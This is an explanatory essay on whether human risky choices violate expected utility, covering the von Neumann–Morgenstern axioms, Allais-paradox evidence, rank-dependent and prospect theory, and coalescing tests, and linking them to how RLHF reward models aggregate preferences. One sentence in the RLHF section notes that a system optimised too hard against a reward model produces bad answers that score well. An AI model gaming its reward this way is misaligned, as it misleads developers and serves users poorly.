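# Whether human choices violate expected utility, and what that means for preference learning

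## What does expected utility require, and how does preference learning work?

Expected utility is a rule for choosing between options whose results depend on chance. A person who follows it assigns each possible result a number, called a utility, averages those numbers weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. Economists have used the rule since the 1940s to predict what people do and to advise them. Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which people compare the outputs of an AI system, a program fits numerical scores to their comparisons, and developers train the system to earn a high average score. Companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Averaging the scores treats people as if they valued risky options by expected utility, but experiments since the 1950s suggest that people often do not.

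### Lotteries and their expected utility

A lottery, also called a gamble or prospect, is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200, written ($100, 0.5; $300, 0.3; $200, 0.2). Each outcome with its probability is called a branch, so this lottery has three branches.

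"Lottery" is a technical term that covers much more than games. A bet on one number at a European roulette wheel is a lottery, with a 1/37 chance of winning. In an example from Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, an operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients is also a lottery, as long as the patient is willing to act as if she knew the probability. A bet on a football match is usually not a lottery, because nobody knows the probability of events such as an injury to the striker. Economists speak of "risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and of "uncertainty" when she does not.

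The simplest way to value a lottery is by its average payout, or expected value, which for the lottery above is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180. People do not choose this way. *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk* (Birnbaum, 2018) describes a choice between $45 for sure and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Most people take the $45, although the flip pays $50 on average. In a more extreme case, which troubled eighteenth-century mathematicians, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The expected value of this game is infinite, yet most people say they would rather have $20.

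Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people average the utility of money and not the money itself. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the person's utility function. Suppose that u(x) is the square root of x. Then $100 has utility 10, $0 has utility 0, and the coin flip has expected utility 5. The sure $45 has utility of about 6.7, so this person takes it. In fact she would take any sure amount above $25, because $25 is the sum whose utility is exactly 5. The first $25 adds as much utility for her as the next $75 does. Someone whose utility function bends the other way, say u(x) = x², would turn down a sure $70 for the same flip.

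Strictly, the outcomes are levels of total wealth, so the rule's predictions depend on how much a person already owns. Birnbaum works through the coin flip for two people with the same square-root utility function, one who owns $50 and one who owns $1,000. The poorer person prefers $45 to the flip (a utility of 9.75 against 9.66), while the richer one would pay $45 for the flip (31.69 with it against 31.62 without).

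In both cases, the curve of u alone explains the attitude to risk, because the probabilities enter the formula unchanged. The formula can't represent a person who feels that a one-in-a-hundred chance counts for more than a hundredth, or who gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Why average utilities at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the answer that most economists came to accept, in work first published in 1944. They began with a person's preferences between lotteries, assumed nothing about numbers in her head, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks lotteries by the expected utility of some function u. The conditions, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

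- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then there is some probability p that makes B exactly as good as a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: for any probability p above zero, A is at least as good as B if and only if a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise.

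Each axiom has its critics. Completeness covers every lottery one could define, and the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that a person may have no honest preference between highly hypothetical ones. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for £10. People do take such risks, as Stefánsson notes, when they cross the street to pick up a £10 note, although the implication sounds absurd at first. Transitivity has the strongest defence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original option back and less money.

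Independence needs an example. Take the person who prefers $45 to the coin flip, and suppose that she must first roll a die. On an odd number she goes home with nothing; on an even number she receives whichever option she picked beforehand. The odd numbers treat both options alike, so by independence she should still pick the $45. In the formula, the shared part appears on both sides and cancels:

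p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) ≥ p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C) exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)

Every rule that adds up probability-weighted utilities must have this property. It is also the most criticized axiom. The criticism began with a pair of choice problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

The proof of the theorem shows where the utilities come from. The worst outcome, $0, gets utility 0, and the best, $100, gets utility 1. Continuity guarantees that some chance of winning $100 (and otherwise nothing) is exactly as good to the person as $25 for sure. That chance is the utility of $25, which is one half for the square-root person. Every other outcome gets its utility the same way. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of $100 leaves the lottery's value unchanged. The result is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries that all end in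 $100 or $0. Multiplying the probabilities along each path to $100 and adding the products gives an overall chance of winning $100 equal to p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility. The person prefers a better chance of $100 to a worse one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant, changes none of the rankings, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. So the theorem determines a utility function except for its scale and origin. The ratios between differences in utility stay the same under any such change. In Stefánsson's illustration, someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and finds a banana exactly as good as a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus fruit. The banana's utility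 is then three quarters of the way from citrus fruit to apple, so the difference between banana and citrus fruit is three times the difference between apple and banana.

These differences describe how one person trades off outcomes under risk. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether they also measure how strongly she wants each fruit. Because we can rescale each person's utilities separately, the theorem gives no way to compare two people's utilities.

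### Lotteries that differ only in their description

Multiplying the probabilities along each path, as in the proof, turns a lottery with several stages into a lottery with one. This step assumes that the person is indifferent between the two. Many textbooks do not list this assumption as an axiom. They define a lottery as a probability distribution over final outcomes, so two descriptions with the same distribution describe the same lottery.

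The psychologist Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, objected that this convention relies on an unstated, separate and very strong principle of rationality. He counted four principles behind the theory and thought that one of them, indifference between formally equivalent descriptions, was the least plausible and the least studied. Stefánsson makes part of this principle explicit as a fifth axiom, which he describes as "often forgotten".

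The principle covers several claims that one can test separately:

- Coalescing: one can merge branches with the same outcome by adding their probabilities. A lottery with an 11% chance of $1 million is worth the same as one that lists a 10% chance of $1 million and then a further 1% chance of $1 million, an example from Birnbaum.
- Event commutativity: if a prize requires two independent events, their order does not matter. A ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and a die shows six has the same value whether the coin or the die goes first.
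- Reduction of compound lotteries: a lottery in stages is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. £5,000 for three heads in a row is worth the same as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance is one in eight either way.

The arithmetic is not in doubt, but only experiments can show whether people value the two descriptions alike, and in 1990 Luce found surprisingly little data on this. He suspected that few such equivalences would hold up, because students of decision theory have great difficulty recognizing any but the simplest. By contrast, he thought many people seemed to follow the logic of event commutativity, though some might still prefer one event to happen before the other. People can also have legitimate reasons to care about the stages themselves. Someone who enjoys or hates the suspense of three tosses violates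 reduction without making an arithmetic mistake.

The hidden principle also makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter leaves out the die and offers the person who chose $45 over the coin flip a 50% chance of $45 or a 25% chance of $100. The final probabilities are the same as those she faced with the die, but now she chooses the 25% chance of $100. She may have violated independence. Or she may respect independence when she can see the two stages, but not regard the one-stage version as the same choice. The experimenter cannot tell which from these answers alone, and the two explanations call for different theories.

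### From comparisons to a trained system

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can say which of two answers is better. In an influential early experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of agents playing Atari video games. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the method OpenAI published in 2022 for its InstructGPT model as the standard recipe for language models.

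Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on example questions with good answers, around 10,000 in the standard recipe. Then they collect comparisons. A worker sees a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training, developers usually reduce this rating to a choice of one answer over the other. The chosen answer may still be wrong, but less so than the other.

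The next step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item i has a score rᵢ and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Judges prefer an item that leads by one point about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. The same is true of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Doubling every utility also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but doubling every Bradley–Terry score changes the predictions, because the gap between two scores reflects how consistently judges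 choose one item over the other. The gap between two utilities reflects the risks that a person will accept.

A table of scores for past answers would be of no use for new ones, so developers fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer y to any prompt x a score r(x, y). It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

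−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step changes the scores more. InstructGPT's developers trained their reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts.

Finally, developers train the language model itself against the reward model. For each prompt the language model has some probability of producing each possible answer; the term for this set of probabilities is a policy, written π. Training adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

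(expected value of r(x, y) when π produces y) − β × (distance of π from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a system trained too hard to maximize the reward model's scores produces bad answers that score well.

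RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF but adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many developers also use comparisons made by other AI systems. The mix of human and AI judgments behind the leading models is not public.

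Without the penalty, the training objective has the same form as expected utility, with answers in place of outcomes, the policy's probabilities in place of the lottery's, and the reward in place of utility. Lambert writes that in theory the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives designers "license" to build such reward functions. He adds that real preferences fit the theorem's assumptions poorly, because preferences drift over time, may fail to be transitive, and depend on how an interface displays the options. Real preferences also fit poorly with independence and the equivalence of descriptions, two assumptions that psychologists have tested directly with lotteries for money.

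Do people's choices between lotteries depart from expected utility in systematic ways that error alone cannot explain? If so, which departures remain when developers pool many people's choices into one reward model, and what goes wrong when developers ignore those departures?

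## Do people violate the independence axiom, and how does rank-dependent utility explain it?

Many people violate the independence axiom, but how many do, and in which direction, depends on the prizes and on how the experimenter presents the choice. The evidence begins with two pairs of choices that Allais published in 1953 as thought experiments, so that readers could notice themselves violating the axiom.

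### Allais's two problems

Economists call the first pair the common consequence problem, or simply the Allais paradox. The prizes are in French francs. First, choose between

- A: 100 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then between

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

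Many people choose A and then D. Each choice looks sensible on its own. Option A makes the chooser rich without any risk, and D offers five times the prize of C for almost the same chance. But no utility function allows both. With amounts in millions, a strict preference for A means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

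A strict preference for D means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

which is the reverse of the inequality that follows from choosing A. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of a common consequence: 100 million in A and B, nothing in C and D. Independence requires that this shared part make no difference.

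The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller, hypothetical prizes in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. They found that 82% of respondents preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

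Allais's other pair is the common ratio problem. In the 1979 version, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. At least 45% must therefore have made both choices. Setting u(0) to zero, the first choice requires

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

The second requires

0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

and multiplying this by four gives

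0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000)

Each option in the second choice is a one-in-four chance of playing the corresponding option in the first. This is the same kind of mixture as the die roll in the $45 example, and independence again implies that the mixing should not change which option a person prefers.

Allais-type choices also appear among people who handle risk for a living and when no probabilities are stated. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, 68% preferred $25,000 for sure to a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second choice was the same except that neither option paid anything if the change was below 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet. Just over half (53%) had both preferences.

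### How often the effects appear

By the 1980s most economists regarded the Allais paradox as a robust finding, and it prompted many of the theories meant to replace expected utility. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, instead call it a "fragile empirical finding". They collected the choices from 81 experiments in 29 studies. For *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), they collected 14,909 pairs of choices on the common-ratio effect from 143 experimental designs in 39 articles.

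A person who faces both choices in a problem can answer in four ways. Taking the safer option both times, or the riskier option both times, is consistent with expected utility. The other two answers violate it. They are the Allais pattern, which is taking the safer option first and the riskier one second, as Allais expected, and the reverse pattern, which is taking the riskier option first and the safer one second. An experiment counts as showing the effect if the Allais pattern is significantly more common than the reverse.

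| Problem | Designs | Allais pattern more common | No significant difference | Reverse pattern more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | 81 | 38 (46.9%) | 27 (33.3%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59.4%) | 43 (30.1%) | 15 (10.5%) |

These counts are a poor guide to how many people violate the axiom, as two experiments show. Both are among the 83 whose results are listed in the manuscript version of the Allais study. In one, a laboratory experiment with small hypothetical prizes, 95% of the 79 students chose consistently with expected utility, but it counts as showing the effect because the other 5% all gave the Allais pattern. In the other, 30% of the 20 participants gave the Allais pattern and 30% gave the reverse, so it counts as showing no effect even though most participants violated independence.

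The counts also depend on which designs experimenters chose. Blavatskyy and colleagues acknowledge that the 59.4% would have been different if researchers had favoured other prizes and probabilities. They argue that selective publication is less of a worry, since many of the experiments were about something else, such as group decisions or drug use, and just included an Allais problem.

The Allais effect tends to appear when prizes are large and hypothetical. Across the experiments in their manuscript, Blavatskyy and colleagues found about three Allais patterns for every reverse pattern when the prizes were hypothetical, while the reverse pattern was slightly more common when the experimenters paid real money. The hypothetical prizes were also much larger, because no experimenter pays out millions, so the comparison doesn't show that real payment alone stops people from violating the axiom.

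Huck and Müller (2012) separated the effects of prize size and real payment in an experiment with a representative sample of the Dutch population. With hypothetical prizes in the millions, 34% of participants gave the Allais pattern and 16% the reverse. With a top prize worth about $28, the figures were 15% and 6% when the prize was hypothetical, and 19% and 7% when it was real. In this experiment, prize size had a large effect and real payment had very little. Tversky and Kahneman likewise wrote in 1992 that paying people had not changed any important conclusion in this field.

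The effect of large real prizes is less clear. In the pooled estimates, larger real prizes go with more Allais patterns in the common consequence problem but fewer in the common ratio problem. The common ratio estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between experiments from the same country. I would not rely on either estimate, since few of these experiments paid out large sums.

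Presentation has a clearer effect. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Conlisk, 44% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern in the ordinary version, and 7% showed the reverse. When he presented the lotteries in three steps to another 212 people, only 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% the reverse, while 72% chose consistently with expected utility. From other experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing the options as simple lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raises the share of people who show the Allais pattern by 21 percentage points in the common ratio problem and about 14 points in the common consequence problem.

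People may therefore appear to violate independence partly because they don't treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Birnbaum and others have since split the Allais problem into separate tests to find out which assumption fails.

The frequency of the Allais pattern also depends on the exact prizes and probabilities. The pattern is more common when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as 2,400 is to 2,500. In the common ratio problem, it is also more common when the second pair scales the probabilities down further. In the common consequence problem, it depends heavily on how the riskier option divides the probability it takes from the middle prize between the top prize and nothing. Allais divided his 11% unevenly, with 10% going to the top prize and 1% to nothing. Experiments that divide it evenly tend to find the reverse pattern. Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, with 25% going to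 each, found 44% reverse patterns and 4% Allais patterns.

Random error might explain some of the common ratio effect, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, still find the effect "highly prevalent" with a test designed to withstand such error. The reverse patterns also violate expected utility, and they are a problem for any theory built to explain only the direction Allais predicted.

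### Why not just weight each probability?

In Allais's first choice, moving from B to A removes a 1% chance of nothing, and people care a lot about it. In the second, the same 1% is the difference between an 11% chance of winning and a 10% chance, and people barely care. An obvious repair is to keep the utilities and let people transform the probabilities. Let w be a weighting function that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992

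w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ controls the curvature. If γ = 1, then w(p) = p. With their estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, the function gives these weights:

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.607 | 0.912 |

The probability weighting curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity. People treat impossibility and certainty as reference points, and a change in probability matters less to them the further it is from either.

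In their original 1979 theory, Kahneman and Tversky weighted each branch separately, so that a lottery was worth w(p₁)u(x₁) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ). This works for a lottery with one prize, but with more prizes it can give a higher value to an option that is worse in every respect.

One lottery offers a 10% chance of $100, and a second offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Both otherwise pay nothing. The first stochastically dominates the second, which has the same chance of winning but sometimes pays $1 less. But if each branch is weighted separately, the two 5% branches have a total weight of 0.263, while the single 10% branch has a weight of only 0.186. With the 1992 utility function for gains, u(x) = x^0.88, the worse lottery scores 15.1 and the better one 10.7.

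The problem gets worse with more outcomes. Suppose a lottery has a 5% chance of paying each whole-dollar amount from $81 to $100. The twenty weights add up to 2.63, so the formula values the lottery at more than twice as much as a sure $100, even though the lottery can't pay more than $100.

Kahneman and Tversky saw the problem and assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating the rest. With this assumption, the theory no longer predicts the absurd choices, but it still assigns the absurd values, and most economists found the fix unsatisfying. The 1979 theory also officially covered only lotteries with at most two nonzero outcomes.

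### Weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin found a better repair in 1982. Instead of transforming the probability of each outcome, one transforms the probability of doing at least that well, and takes differences. The result is rank-dependent utility. List the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. Then

RDU(L) = w(p₁)u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]u(xₙ)

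The weight of an outcome is w(the chance of getting it or something better) minus w(the chance of getting something strictly better). The weights always add up to 1. If w(p) = p, each weight is just the outcome's probability and the formula becomes expected utility.

In the example above, the 5% chance of $100 now gets a weight of w(0.05), or 0.132, and the 5% chance of $99 gets w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 0.055. Their total weight is w(0.10), or 0.186, the same as the single 10% branch, so reducing the prize from $100 to $99 in half of those cases can only lower the value. Two branches that pay the same amount also have the same total weight as one merged branch, so rank-dependent utility satisfies coalescing.

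The reason that it never violates dominance is easier to see if one writes the formula differently. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, do this for a lottery that pays X with probability p, Y with probability q and Z otherwise, where X > Y > Z:

RDU = u(Z) + w(p + q)[u(Y) − u(Z)] + w(p)[u(X) − u(Y)]

The person gets at least Z for certain. With probability p + q she gets the step up from Z to Y, and with probability p she also gets the step up from Y to X. A dominating lottery gives her at least as high a chance of every step and a higher chance of at least one. Since w is increasing and every step has positive utility, the dominating lottery has a higher value.

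Cumulative prospect theory, the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, adds a reference point, usually what the person has now. It values gains and losses separately and then adds the two parts:

V(L) = sum over gains of π⁺ᵢv(xᵢ) + sum over losses of π⁻ⱼv(xⱼ)

π⁺ᵢ = w⁺(chance of xᵢ or better) − w⁺(chance of strictly better than xᵢ)

π⁻ⱼ = w⁻(chance of xⱼ or worse) − w⁻(chance of strictly worse than xⱼ)

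The theory ranks gains from the top down and losses from the bottom up. A value function v replaces utility, with v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, making a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting functions have the form given above, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When a lottery has both gains and losses, the weights need not add up to 1.

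These numbers, which have become standard, come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman paid each student a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a lottery with two outcomes next to a series of sure amounts, and the students said which they preferred. The experimenters used the point where a student switched to estimate the sure amount she found as good as the lottery. They then fitted the parameters for each student and reported the medians.

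The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. She would have paid up to $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, and up to $84 to avoid a 95% chance. Students tended to take risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and to avoid risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. This pattern is hard to explain with a utility function alone, because the attitude to risk reverses as the probability changes, even though the amount at stake stays the same.

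### Working through the two problems

In the common ratio problem all the prizes are gains, so only the first part of the formula matters. The values of the two prizes are

v(3,000) = 3,000^0.88 ≈ 1,148

v(4,000) = 4,000^0.88 ≈ 1,478

For the first choice, w(0.8) is about 0.607:

- 3,000 for certain: 1 × 1,148 = 1,148
- an 80% chance of 4,000: 0.607 × 1,478 ≈ 898

The model chooses the safe option. For the second choice, w(0.25) is about 0.291 and w(0.20) about 0.261:

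- a 25% chance of 3,000: 0.291 × 1,148 ≈ 334
- a 20% chance of 4,000: 0.261 × 1,478 ≈ 386

Rank-dependent utility now predicts the riskier choice, which most people made in 1979. Expected utility with the same utility function would predict the riskier choice both times, because 0.8 × 1,478 is about 1,183, which is more than the safer option's utility.

The model predicts the Allais pattern for a range of prizes. The person takes the safe option in the first choice if v(3,000)/v(4,000) is more than 0.607, and the riskier option in the second if this ratio is less than w(0.20)/w(0.25), or 0.897. The actual ratio is 0.776, which meets both conditions. Under expected utility both thresholds are 0.8, so no ratio can meet both. The range also explains part of the replication record, because the effect disappears for prizes outside it. If the middle prize were half of the top prize, for example,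 the ratio would be 0.543, and the model predicts that the person would take the riskier option both times.

Rank-dependent utility explains the common consequence problem in a similar way. In the 1979 version, the 1% chance of nothing in the first choice gets a weight of 1 − w(0.99), about 0.088. In the second choice, raising the chance of winning from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.005 to the weight on winning. The same percentage point gets about seventeen times as much weight in the first choice, so the model predicts that people will choose the sure 2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

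I see three limits to this success. First, it relies on w(0.99), but Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

The 1992 values also fail to predict the choice of A and then D with Allais's own numbers. With an exponent of 0.88, 500 million francs are worth about four times as much as 100 million, and the model predicts B and then D. To get A and then D with the same weighting function, 100 million would have to be worth between 68% and 95% as much as 500 million. That is plausible for someone whose life either sum would transform, but then much of the explanation comes from the shape of the utility function. The exponent was estimated from prizes of at most $400, so its failure with sums this large is not surprising.

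The reverse patterns are harder to explain. In an example with prizes in roughly the proportions of Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, the choice is between $40 for certain and a lottery with a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of nothing. The model assigns a value of 25.7 to the sure $40 and 23.9 to the lottery, so it predicts the safe choice. Removing the shared 50% chance of $40 leaves a 50% chance of $40, valued at 10.8, and a 25% chance of $100, valued at 16.7, so the model now predicts the risky choice. These two predictions form the Allais pattern, which 4% of the participants showed, while 44% showed the reverse. Rank-dependent utility could produce the reverse pattern, but only with a weighting function of a different shape.

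### Do weights really depend on rank?

Most experiments that estimate weighting functions use lotteries with two outcomes, which are poorly suited to testing whether rank matters. Bernheim and Sprenger devised a more direct test using lotteries with three outcomes.

An illustrative lottery offers a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of $20 and a 30% chance of $10. The experimenter adds a little to the $20 and asks how much the $10 would have to fall to leave the person as well off as before. Bernheim and Sprenger call this decrease the equalizing reduction. It is larger when the person gives more weight to the $20 outcome relative to the $10 outcome.

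Now let X change from $15 to $30. The probabilities stay the same and $10 is still the worst outcome, but $20 drops from best to second best. Under expected utility, and under the original 1979 theory with its separate weights, X does not affect the equalizing reduction. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of the $20 outcome changes from w(0.3) to w(0.7) − w(0.4). With the 1992 weighting function it falls from 0.318 to 0.164, so the equalizing reduction should fall by almost half.

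The test needs no assumption about the shape of u or w. For small changes, the percentage change in the equalizing reduction equals the percentage change in the weight. Using conventional estimates, Bernheim and Sprenger predicted that the equalizing reduction would fall by 22% to 46% in their experiment. The changes they observed ranged from −3% to +3%, and they could rule out any change in the weights larger than 7% with 95% confidence.

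A nearly straight weighting function would also produce this result, since rank would then hardly matter. The experimenters checked by changing the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed, and found clear curvature. The function was about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) point out in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* that, under cumulative prospect theory, one set of answers has to be interpreted as evidence of linear weighting and another set, from the same kind of task, as evidence of highly nonlinear weighting.

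One objection is that participants may ignore X, because it is the same in both lotteries, and compare only what differs. Their answers would then show no effect of rank even if rank affects how they value each lottery on its own. This is a serious possibility because Weber and Kirsner (1997) found more support for rank dependence when people priced lotteries one at a time than when they chose between them.

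Bernheim and Sprenger responded with a version in which they added money to X and took it away from the other two outcomes. All three amounts then differed between the options, leaving no shared amount to cancel. Cumulative prospect theory predicts jumps in opposite directions when X falls from best to middle and when it falls from middle to worst. They again found no sign of rank dependence. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, though people could still use some other shortcut when comparing lotteries this similar.

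Peter Wakker, a theorist of rank-dependent models who helped Tversky and Kahneman with the mathematics of their 1992 paper, wrote commentaries on the experiment, and Bernheim and Sprenger published a response in 2023.

The 1979 theory, which weights each probability separately rather than by rank, does not fit the evidence either. In a further experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger asked people what sure amount they found as good as a lottery, then split one of the lottery's prizes into two, one slightly higher and one slightly lower. With standard parameters, the 1979 theory predicts that the split should make the lottery suddenly more valuable, while cumulative prospect theory predicts no sudden change. Instead, the split made the lottery suddenly less valuable to people. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities separately but also dislike lotteries with many outcomes,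 because these are harder to understand. This dislike could also explain the special appeal of a sure thing in Allais's problems, since a sure thing has only one outcome.

The dispute does not affect the explanation of the common ratio effect, because every lottery in that problem has at most one prize, and the separate and rank-dependent formulas then give the same value, w(p)v(x). Both formulas also predict the same choices in the 1979 common consequence problem, although they assign different values to the three-outcome lottery. They differ in how they divide the weight among several prizes, and in what happens when someone lists one prize as two.

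## Does splitting an outcome into branches change what people choose?

Splitting an outcome into branches often changes what people choose, and in some problems it reverses which option the majority prefers. For example, an experimenter can describe a lottery with a 20% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $10 as three branches: a 10% chance of $100, another 10% chance of $100, and an 80% chance of $10. The principle of coalescing requires both versions to have the same value.

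Expected utility and rank-dependent utility both imply coalescing. Let two branches pay x with probabilities p and q, and let r be the chance of an outcome better than x. Together the two branches contribute

EU: p·u(x) + q·u(x) = (p + q)·u(x)

RDU: [w(r + p) − w(r)]·u(x) + [w(r + p + q) − w(r + p)]·u(x) = [w(r + p + q) − w(r)]·u(x)

The right-hand side is each formula's term for a single branch with probability p + q. In the example, the 1992 weighting function gives the two $100 branches weights of 0.186 and 0.075, which add up to 0.261, the weight of the merged branch. The algebra holds for any u and w, so if people systematically treat the two descriptions differently, no choice of utility or weighting function can make either theory fit their choices. The same is true of cumulative prospect theory.

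The 1979 version of prospect theory, which weights each branch separately, would give the two $100 branches a total weight of 0.373. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by also assuming that people merge equal outcomes before they evaluate a lottery. In 2003, Kahneman recalled that they had imagined a graduate student looking for flaws in the theory. He thought the student's counterexample would fail because "most decision makers will spontaneously transform" the split lottery into the merged one. Birnbaum (2006), in *Evidence against prospect theories in gambles with positive, negative, and mixed consequences*, quotes the passage and argues that people do not do this.

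### One pair of lotteries, described twice

The simplest test asks people to choose between two lotteries and later asks again with the branches split. One of Birnbaum's pairs, which Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, reproduce, begins with

- A: an 85% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of $50
- B: a 95% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $7

and 74% of people chose A. The split version is

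- A: an 85% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $50 and a 5% chance of $50
- B: an 85% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $7

and only 38% chose A. Each lottery offers the same chances of the same prizes as before.

The experimenter has split the worse outcome of A ($50) and the better outcome of B ($100). In Birnbaum's interpretation, people give an outcome more weight when it is split into more branches, so A looks worse and B looks better.

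Neither version of prospect theory produces this reversal with the standard parameters. Cumulative prospect theory values A at 48.4 and B at 46.8 however the experimenter describes them, so it predicts A both times. The 1979 formula, without the merging assumption, predicts B both times. It values A at 44.7 and B at 46.4 before the split, and A at 47.6 and B at 49.1 after it. Splitting any prize raises a lottery's value under that formula, even when the prize is the lottery's worst outcome.

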